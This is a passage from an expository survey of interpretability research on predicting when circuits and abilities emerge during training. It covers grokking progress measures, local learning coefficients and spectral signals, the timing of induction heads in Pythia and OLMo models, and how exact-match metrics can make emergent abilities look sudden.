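Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of the circuit had already formed. They defined two progress measures, continuous quantities that change before the visible improvement. To compute either one, they first split the network's output scores into waves.

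Restricted loss is the loss when researchers keep only the key frequencies (and a constant) in the output. It falls when the general method begins to give good answers by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when researchers remove only the key frequencies. It rises when the network comes to depend on the general method for examples it had memorised.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
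|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The ordinary training and test curves stayed flat for about 8,000 epochs while the circuit grew. The network already answered the training examples correctly, so a change in how it produced those answers didn't show in the training curve. The test curve stayed flat because leftover memorising components still affected the output on unseen pairs. Test performance jumped only after training had removed those components, by which time the circuit was largely complete.

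Eight thousand epochs would be a long lead time, but nobody could have used it during that run, because both measures require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by studying the finished network. Another run may use different frequencies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), these transformers use three to eight frequencies, and different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

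The appropriate measure also depends on the arithmetic operation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) introduces two wave-based measures and finds that one tracks progress in addition and the other in multiplication. If even a switch from addition to multiplication requires a new measure, a measure designed for one kind of belief story may not work for another.

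Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the sudden improvement will come. A smooth rise in excluded loss shows that a general method is forming, but they know of no level at which the improvement is imminent.

### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, which makes the total loss

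$$L = L_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{fit}}$ measures errors on the training data, $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes how this penalty produces the late improvement. Suppose a memorising circuit and a general circuit both answer every training example correctly. Training can still reduce the total loss by shrinking the weights, or by increasing the output scores to make those answers more confident. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores from smaller weights, so moving weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one lowers the total loss.

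A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. The general circuit handles new examples without storing anything more. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit is more efficient.

Grokking also requires the model to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation in which they could set the speed and efficiency of each circuit. When the two circuits learned equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss. When the general circuit was less efficient, it never grew.

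The theory predicted two effects that no one had reported, and experiments confirmed both. In the first, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking, a network that has already grokked loses its ability if training continues on a dataset well below the critical size. In the second, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size can improve late but only partway, in one case to 83% test accuracy. Correctly detecting that a circuit is forming is therefore not enough to predict how good the final model will be, and a circuit that has formed may not last if the training data change.

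Explicit weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues left it out of the division run described above. Nanda and colleagues cite research suggesting that instabilities in the optimiser can have a similar effect.

The starting weights also matter. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic by adjusting the overall size of the weights. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that training shifts smoothly between grokking and steady learning as the starting weights grow, with the data, architecture and regularisation unchanged. The delay therefore depends heavily on how developers train the network, and two runs that learn the same task could give very different amounts of warning.

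### How far the comparison with physics goes

Researchers often describe grokking as a phase transition. Barez and colleagues use the term for any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or internals, whether or not it is abrupt. Physicists use it more strictly. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) gives the example of water and vapour, where the laws governing the molecules are smooth and a truly sharp transition appears only because there are so many molecules. A steep curve from one network is not enough to establish a phase transition in the physicists' sense.

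Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, carried out a proper test on modular addition. Physicists check whether a change becomes sharper as the system gets larger. Bi and colleagues used the modulus $p$ as the size and kept the transformer fixed. For each modulus they varied the fraction of the addition table in the training set and trained 50 networks from different random starting points. In each finished network they measured

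$$m = \log\frac{p_1 + \dots + p_5}{p_6 + \dots + p_d}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the variation in the network's activations that lies along the $j$-th strongest of $d$ directions. A high $m$ means that the network has organised its activations around a few directions.

As the modulus grew, the change from low to high $m$ became sharper and stayed near the same training fraction, about 39% in the first set of experiments and 42% in a denser set with larger moduli. Differences between networks with the same settings also kept growing with size, whereas they would have leveled off if the change were merely gradual. Grokking on this task therefore resembles a physical transition in these respects.

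Bi and colleagues could not determine whether grokking is a continuous transition or a first-order one, like boiling. The answer would matter for early warning because, in physics, fluctuations grow as a system approaches a continuous transition, but a first-order transition can occur without this warning sign.

Their result also concerns the amount of training data, not the progress of a single run. It helps predict which networks will reach the general solution, but not when. It doesn't justify extrapolating from small language models to large ones either. Bi and colleagues argue that adding layers or parameters produces a different kind of system, whereas this sort of test needs a larger version of the same one.

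### Signals that don't require a known circuit

Restricted loss is of no use for an ability that nobody has yet explained, so some researchers look for general signs that a network is reorganising. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how freely the weights near a checkpoint can change without raising the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

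$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the LLC. Imagine a network with two weights, $x$ and $y$. If the loss is $x^2 + y^2$, the settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc with an area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $x^2$, then $y$ can take any value, the disc becomes a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. A lower LLC means that more of the weights are free to vary, so it also serves as a measure of how simple the network is.

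Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real network. Hoogland and colleagues instead take many small random steps around a checkpoint $w^*$ and see how much the average loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ training samples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random steps, and $\beta$ controls how strongly those steps favour low loss.

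They estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and treated plateaus in the LLC curve as boundaries between stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow another. By step 6,500, it had learned common short phrases. The induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, formed during the next two stages, up to step 17,000. They found no significant change that matched a fifth stage.

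During the second stage, the heads of the induction circuit began passing information to each other before the model's output or the heads' attention patterns measurably changed. As with modular addition, the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had already seen the finished model.

The LLC can be measured without such knowledge, but it does not show what has changed. An induction circuit and a belief-tracking circuit would both appear as a bend in the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues expect the method to detect only large-scale developments. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which makes forecasts within a training run, classes their method as retrospective.

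Barez and colleagues describe more specific variants of the LLC, for a single attention head or a chosen kind of text. A variant computed on false-belief stories could in principle narrow the search to belief tracking. These variants take a lot of compute, though, and so far researchers have demonstrated them only on toy models.

Spectral signals are cheaper. Like the quantity $m$ above, they describe how the variation in a network's activations is spread over different directions. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses the normalised entropy

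$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_j \log p_j$$

which is 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all $d$ directions and 0 when it lies along just one. In its grokking experiments, the entropy fell past a threshold before the network generalised. Computing it adds less than 1% to the cost of a training step. The threshold depends on the task, however, and the paper does not propose a universal value. A developer facing a new ability would see the entropy falling without knowing how far it had to go.

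*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compares runs that grokked with runs that had no weight decay. The gap between the strongest direction and the next grew during training in the runs that grokked, but stayed as small as it was at the start in the runs without weight decay. This is encouraging, but weight decay alters the weights whether or not a network is about to generalise, so it may directly cause some of the difference. Runs with weight decay but too little data to generalise would make a stricter comparison.

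Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived spectral warning signs in four settings. One sign is modelled on heat capacity, which in many physical systems rises sharply near a transition. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* points out that they did not report a lead time or a false-alarm rate, or compare their indicators with simpler ones. The spectral indicator it tried looked promising at first but failed a confirmation test. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), a related signal rises around the time of the transition, so it helps to locate the transition but may come too late to forecast it.

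### Looking for grokking in language models

Nanda and colleagues' network saw each of its roughly 3,800 training pairs tens of thousands of times. Language models usually see most of their training text about once, so they have much less opportunity to memorise a task completely and then replace the memorised answers. In modular addition, that replacement kept the circuit hidden.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became and stayed low, then matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions. Within the matched groups, accuracy on the questions improved some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later. The model therefore did not grok all at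 once.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. As training went on, similar texts took increasingly similar routes. Two measures of this routing correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or more in absolute value in all four subject areas. The correlations for training loss were mostly weaker and varied in sign.

Li and colleagues used at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. This makes high correlations easier to obtain, because any two quantities that change steadily over such a period will correlate. It also means that the routing measures follow an improvement already under way. The definition of a memorised text also depends on the loss at the final checkpoint, which is unknown during training.

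Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object, in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. Muckatira and colleagues avoided this problem by testing grammar, which requires no fine-tuning. Their models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, had to give a higher probability to a correct sentence such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" than to the same sentence ending in "this sketches".

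They split the test sentences by whether the key phrase, in either its correct or incorrect form, appeared word for word in the training text. In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy reached 80% on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps earlier than on the unfamiliar ones, across five kinds of grammar. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay. Other explanations remain possible, since phrases that appear in the training text may also contain more common words. The five test sets were also strictly selected from 67, and a sixth candidate was dropped because it showed no delay.

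Muckatira and colleagues also tracked an internal signal. At each checkpoint, they took the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect sentences with familiar phrases, then tested whether that direction separated correct from incorrect sentences with unfamiliar phrases. For irregular past participles, it separated them well from early on, even though accuracy on the unfamiliar phrases lagged by 500 to 600 steps, so the signal would have given an early warning. For one kind of subject-verb agreement, the separation stayed close to chance while the model learned the rule, so the signal would have missed that ability.

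These delays are also very short. The whole training run covered about 200 million tokens, so even 900 steps is only about 90 million tokens. Most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a delay this short would usually fall between two of them. Researchers who want to know whether belief tracking forms before it affects a model's answers may need to train their own models and save checkpoints far more often.

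Researchers could also adapt the idea behind excluded loss. A shortcut, such as always naming the first place in the story, gives the right answer to many false-belief questions and could hide a growing circuit, as memorisation did. At each checkpoint, researchers could disable the router that selects between belief and reality and record how much worse the model does on questions it already answers correctly. If this drop in performance grew across checkpoints while accuracy stayed flat on stories where the shortcut fails, the model would be developing belief tracking that its accuracy did not yet show.

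## When circuits form in language models of different sizes

A grokking network learns one task from one small dataset, so it cannot show whether a circuit forms at the same point in small and large language models. Forecasts from one model size to another depend on whether it does. Researchers know most about the timing of the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text.

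### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has to predict the next word after "fig oak tin elm fig". Ordinary English usage doesn't help, but "oak" followed "fig" earlier, so an induction head raises the probability of "oak".

The induction head depends on an earlier layer, because at first nothing at "oak" indicates that "fig" came before it. In that earlier layer, a previous-token head copies each token into the residual stream at the next position. When the model reaches the second "fig", the induction head's query matches the copy of "fig" stored at "oak", so the head attends to "oak" and copies it to the output. This mechanism is similar to the lookbacks involved in belief tracking, but simpler, with "fig" as the address and "oak" as the payload.

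Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify these heads by showing the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A model can't have memorised a random sequence, so it can only predict the second half by looking back at the first. If the sequence has $n$ tokens, a head's prefix-matching score is

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_{i \to i-n+1}$$

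where $\alpha_{i \to j}$ is the attention the head pays to token $j$ from token $i$. With the four words above, the head should attend from position 5, the second "fig", to position 2, the first "oak". A head that always does this scores 1. An induction head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats, a unit of loss, until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, meaning the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. It stayed there for the rest of training and ended at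 about the same value in small and large models.

Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. The change made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". After the change, the models gave "Potter" a lower probability, as we would expect from a head that repeats what followed the same word earlier.

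One-layer models showed no such change, because the previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head. To test this explanation, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key $k_j$ could include part of the key before it:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the value of $s$, which lies between 0 and 1. A single layer can now perform the functions of both heads. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models, removing the induction heads eliminated much of the in-context learning.

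The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models and had only about 15 checkpoints of each. They also point out that something else, such as learning to combine the work of different layers, could have produced both the heads and the ability.

The link also depends on what in-context learning means. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads in Pythia and GPT-2 models, though the two are correlated. Function-vector heads seem to matter more for learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A developer who watched only induction heads could therefore misjudge this kind of learning, even while predicting another kind of in-context learning correctly.

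### What sets the timing

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when induction heads begin to form. One is the batch size $B$, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update to its weights. The other is the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates is

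$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $T = e^{13.26}$, or about 574,000. Each update uses $B \times C$ tokens, so the number of training tokens is

$$N = U B C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The formula therefore predicts that the change starts after about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Doubling the batch size would reduce the number of updates needed by 23% but raise the number of tokens by 55%.

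Model size made no significant difference to when the circuits formed. The team trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and also included Pythia models with up to 7 billion. The formula's predicted token counts correlated with the observed counts at 0.986, and the timing hardly varied between random starting points. But this correlation seems to come from the same runs the team used to fit the formula, so it does not show how well the formula would predict a new model family.

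Even so, this is the clearest example of forecasting when a circuit will form. The forecast needs no measurements from the run it predicts, so a developer could make it before training starts. But researchers could derive it only because they knew what an induction head does and could measure when one formed in many runs that took little compute. Nobody has a comparable set of runs for belief tracking.

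The training data determine whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10% of positions completed a recurrence, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. Reliability affected whether the heads formed more than frequency did. Induction heads also did not form in models trained on ordinary text in sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated pairs.

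A different training task can reverse the effect of context size. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that when a simplified two-layer transformer learns a minimal task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues attribute similar disagreements to two opposing effects. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in ordinary text it also provides more repetitions to learn from and more tokens per update. A formula for when belief tracking emerges might likewise apply only to the kind of training it was fitted on.

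Aoyama and colleagues also found that the heads' scores rose shortly before the model could accurately repeat a random sequence. But the average rank of the correct token among the model's predictions improved at about the same time as the heads' scores. A behavioural test that gave credit for getting closer to the right answer would have provided about as much warning as the circuit.

### Four tasks across the Pythia family

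Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, were the first to follow several circuits through the full training of language models of different sizes. They studied four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens.

- **Indirect object identification:** supply "Mary" after "John gave a drink to", as in the GPT-2 small example.
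- **Gendered pronouns:** continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".
- **Greater-than:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is".

To find a circuit, the researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version that changes the answer, such as one where Mary gives the drink. Interchange interventions on one connection at a time would take too long with many connections and hundreds of checkpoints. Edge attribution patching estimates all their effects together. If a component's activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, the score of a connection is

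$$\text{score} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_k$$

where $g_k$ measures how sensitive the model's performance is to a small change in what the connection carries. The method computes $g_k$ at $m$ points on the way from one prompt to the other. A single measurement at the original prompt could be close to zero even if a large change would matter.

Tigges and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from the corrupted prompt. They did this for each task at many checkpoints. The models could not do the tasks at the earliest checkpoints, so the circuits found there meant little.

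Models of different sizes generally learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the task, larger models learned no faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the indirect-object task fastest. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, which the team tested only on behaviour, learned it at about the same speed as the 160-million-parameter model.

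The important attention heads also appeared at similar points:

| Type of head | What it does | Task | When it forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | continues an earlier pattern | indirect objects, greater-than | soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor | promotes the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11" | greater-than | around the same time |
| Name-mover | copies the correct name to the output | indirect objects | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
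| Copy-suppression | lowers the probability of a repeated name | indirect objects | similar period, at varying speeds |

Name-mover heads formed during or just before the period when models improved at identifying indirect objects, and the greater-than ability appeared immediately after the induction heads. A developer watching these heads would have had little warning of either ability. Pythia's public checkpoints are also too far apart to measure the lead time well, since only about three fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Two models could change more than a billion tokens apart and still seem to change at the same time.

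The Pythia models also share a batch size and a context size, so Aoyama and colleagues' formula would predict the same timing for induction heads at every model size. With batches four times as large, the formula would predict that induction heads start forming after about 2.4 times as many tokens, so the agreement does not mean that 2 billion tokens is a general constant.

### Heads change while the algorithm stays

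Tigges and colleagues found that individual heads could stop performing their function without the model losing the ability. In the 160-million-parameter model, the sixth head of layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head also lost its function, just as a head in layer 11 began performing more of it. Someone monitoring only the layer 4 head would have concluded at 30 billion tokens that the model was losing its ability to identify indirect objects, even though its performance was stable.

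The model's method for finding the answer was more stable than the roles of individual heads. It was largely the method known from GPT-2 small, which detects the repeated name, turns attention away from it and copies the other name. In Pythia, copy-suppression heads also help. For each step, the researchers disrupted the relevant heads and divided the effect by that of disrupting every component that could feed into the step. These shares were generally above 50% and stayed stable after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles. The result held for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences. For instance, the smallest model did not use one type of head that detects repeated names.

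*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a similar change in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model learns subject-verb agreement early, and at first a head in layer 15 carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Later in training, a head in layer 13 takes over, and the neurons that supply and read this information switch to the new route.

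*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) measured how much the induction circuit changes during training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. A head counted as part of the circuit if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread would have given it. About two-thirds of the final circuit's heads had already appeared after 0.3% to 2% of training. But of the heads in the first or final circuit, only 29% to 33% were in both.

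The second figure is much lower because it also counts early heads that later dropped out and final heads that joined late. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had almost entirely stopped attending to the correct token by the end. In OLMo 1B, no heads dropped out, so the low overlap came only from heads that joined late. The final circuits contain just three or four heads, and Xu studied one training run per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

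Some heads that left the circuit became attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token of the text and contribute little to the task. In Pythia, removing three such heads when the circuit first formed lowered accuracy on repeated patterns by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training did not lower it.

Other heads moved to a different step of the same computation. One OLMoE head stopped attending to the token that follows an earlier match and began attending to the match itself. It no longer counted as an induction head, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss for a model that scored only about 4% to 5% on this test. A monitor based on the first attention pattern would have missed this head.

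A monitor should therefore search all heads again at each checkpoint and check that each step of the algorithm still affects the answer. Adding up the scores for one type of head isn't enough, because Tigges and colleagues found that the total for successor heads fell while performance on the greater-than task did not. For belief tracking, researchers could repeat the experiment with the drinks at every checkpoint. If copying a pointer from one story into another still produces the unusual answer that the lookback account predicts, the algorithm is present, whichever heads carry it out.

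*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives another reason to follow the algorithm rather than the list of components. An automated search finds different circuits in the same finished model under different conditions. In Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the core shared by all five searches was less adequate in larger models. Yet the parts that differed were largely interchangeable, and connections found in at least three of the five searches were nearly as accurate as the full circuit in all but the smallest model. A change in the list of components between two checkpoints may therefore come from the search rather than from training.

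Xu also looked for a sign that a head is about to specialise, and found one in the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a head's output uses across a set of prompts. In one Pythia head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens, but the head did not qualify as an induction head until the checkpoint at 6.3 billion. The actual gap was probably much shorter, because Xu did not track this head between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and a separate measurement shows that at least one head in the model had qualified by 2.1 billion. The ratio also rises in heads that take on other functions, so it cannot show which ability will emerge.

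### A circuit that matters less after the final stage

Following the algorithm may still fail if the model comes to rely on something else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a smaller member of the OLMo 2 family. At each one, they found a circuit for indirect object identification and measured its necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{circuit}}}{A_{\text{intact}}}$$

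Here $A_{\text{circuit}}$ is the model's accuracy with the circuit removed, $A_{\text{random}}$ is its accuracy with an equally large random set of similar components removed, and $A_{\text{intact}}$ is its accuracy with nothing removed. If these are 20%, 80% and 100%, the necessity is 60%.

The circuit's necessity was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage at about 4 trillion. The final stage used about 51 billion tokens of selected data and a falling learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. Afterwards, necessity was only 9% to 13%. A monitor that had worked for almost all of training could therefore have become unreliable in roughly the last 1%.

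The drop in necessity does not prove that the model adopted a new algorithm, because necessity also falls if removing random components does more damage than before. Li and Subramani warn that OLMo-2-1B is sensitive to this because it has only 272 attention heads and MLPs. Their other five tasks don't settle the question. Accuracy on several of them was close to chance for most of training, so removing a circuit could do little damage. Measuring steps like those that Tigges and colleagues tested, both before and after the final stage, would show more directly whether the algorithm had changed.

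Prompts within a task also came to share fewer important components. For each prompt, Li and Subramani selected the most important 10% of components and measured what share of them were also important for at least 95% of the other prompts in the task. This share was 44% to 67% in the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. For indirect objects, it was 19% to 26% during the rest of the main stage and 7% after the final stage. A circuit identified early in training may therefore give too simple a picture of how the model will eventually handle varied inputs.

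In five fully trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were also not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but the important neurons varied greatly from prompt to prompt. A supposed belief-tracking circuit made of whole heads and MLPs could therefore be one that the model uses for nearly everything. To check, researchers would need to remove it and test the model on tasks unrelated to beliefs.

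The search method also strongly affects which components are identified as part of a circuit. Li and Subramani compared edge attribution patching with relevance patching. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that edge attribution patching found for two different tasks shared 56%. Tigges and colleagues also tested what particular heads do and how they affect one another, so their conclusions about the indirect-object algorithm are better supported than a list of components alone would be.

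### How far small models can stand in for large ones

Small models can help predict how large ones will learn simple abilities. Tigges and colleagues found that these abilities emerged at similar points in training and relied on similar algorithms in all but the smallest Pythia model, which never learned to identify indirect objects. Larger models used more components for the same task, so forecasters shouldn't expect circuits to stay the same size as models grow.

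*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tests this idea more directly. Its method learns a mapping from the important components of a small model to those of a larger one, and uses it to predict the larger model's circuit. Across two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits often reproduced the larger model's behaviour, and some did so better than circuits found in the larger model directly. The transfer was only partial, but it could reduce the computation needed to search for circuits at each checkpoint.

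Differences in architecture and training data are harder to overcome. In a companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu reports that Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE use different circuits for tasks that combine several simpler operations. Xu argues that if this holds for much larger models, researchers will have to analyse each one separately.

The same information can also have a different role in a larger model. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models, the largest with 57 million parameters excluding embeddings. At every size, a simple classifier could extract some information about who did what to whom. But neurons that responded to the person performing an action helped the smaller models with this task and interfered with it in the larger ones. A forecaster who extrapolated from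 the smaller models would have predicted the wrong effect in the larger ones.

The strongest evidence of similar timing also comes from tasks that researchers chose because small models can do them. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may follow other trends. They suggest that models learn abilities in order of how often the training text requires them, which would explain why models trained on the same data acquire common abilities at similar times. Text that requires a reader to track a false belief is presumably much rarer than text with repeated phrases, so a small model might finish training without learning to track false beliefs.

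Small models may therefore not contain the circuit at all, in which case researchers can't use them to study when it forms. The smallest model in which researchers have demonstrated the lookbacks for belief tracking has 14 billion parameters, more than any Pythia model. Researchers can observe when basic components such as induction heads form in small models, but this happens in roughly the first 2% of training, and the presence of these components doesn't indicate when, or whether, a social ability will appear later in training.

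Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, searched fully trained Pythia models for internal features corresponding to academic subjects such as law and chemistry. Fewer than 5% of these features were active in the model with 160 million parameters, compared with about 95% in the one with 410 million. Activation rates in the smaller models would not have suggested such an abrupt increase.

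However, Sawmya and colleagues defined the features using the 12-billion-parameter model and rotated the smaller models' activations to match that model's as closely as possible. This procedure could miss a subject that a small model represents differently. Some of the jump may therefore reflect the size at which a model's activations become similar enough to the largest model's for the method to work.

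## Telling a real jump from an effect of the metric

The choice of metric can exaggerate jumps in a model's test scores as well as in its internal features. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how many sudden improvements in model abilities come from this choice. If a jump does, a better metric might have shown the ability developing in smaller models or at earlier checkpoints, but if the jump is real, developers need another kind of warning.

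### Abilities that seem to appear at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples. In one, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

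Another case is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Given a single worked example, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

However, the size at which an ability appears can vary. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where two models more than twice as large did not, possibly because its training data were better.

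Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring could explain the jumps. On six tasks, small models assigned steadily more probability to the right answers as they grew, while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not explain why the scores eventually rose, or at what model size. Some jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose among given options, so a lack of partial credit could not fully explain them.

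### How exact match can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the metric produces many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. Exact match gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the expected score is

$$\text{exact match} = p^L$$

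while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When a model's per-token accuracy on a ten-token answer rises from 0.50 to 0.80, its expected errors fall from five to two, but its exact-match score is still only 11%. Raising the accuracy to 0.95 brings the score to 60%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real answers, but it reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

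Small tests make the jump look sharper. At $p = 0.50$, the model has about a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it appears to lack an ability that it has in a weak form.

Multiple-choice accuracy has a similar problem because an answer counts as correct only when the right option is the most probable one. A model's probability for the right option could rise from 10% to 40%, and the answer would still count as wrong if another option had 45%.

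### Removing jumps and creating them

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with size when the answers had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

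They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had found there appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tasks use those two metrics. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, the jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities the model gives to the options.

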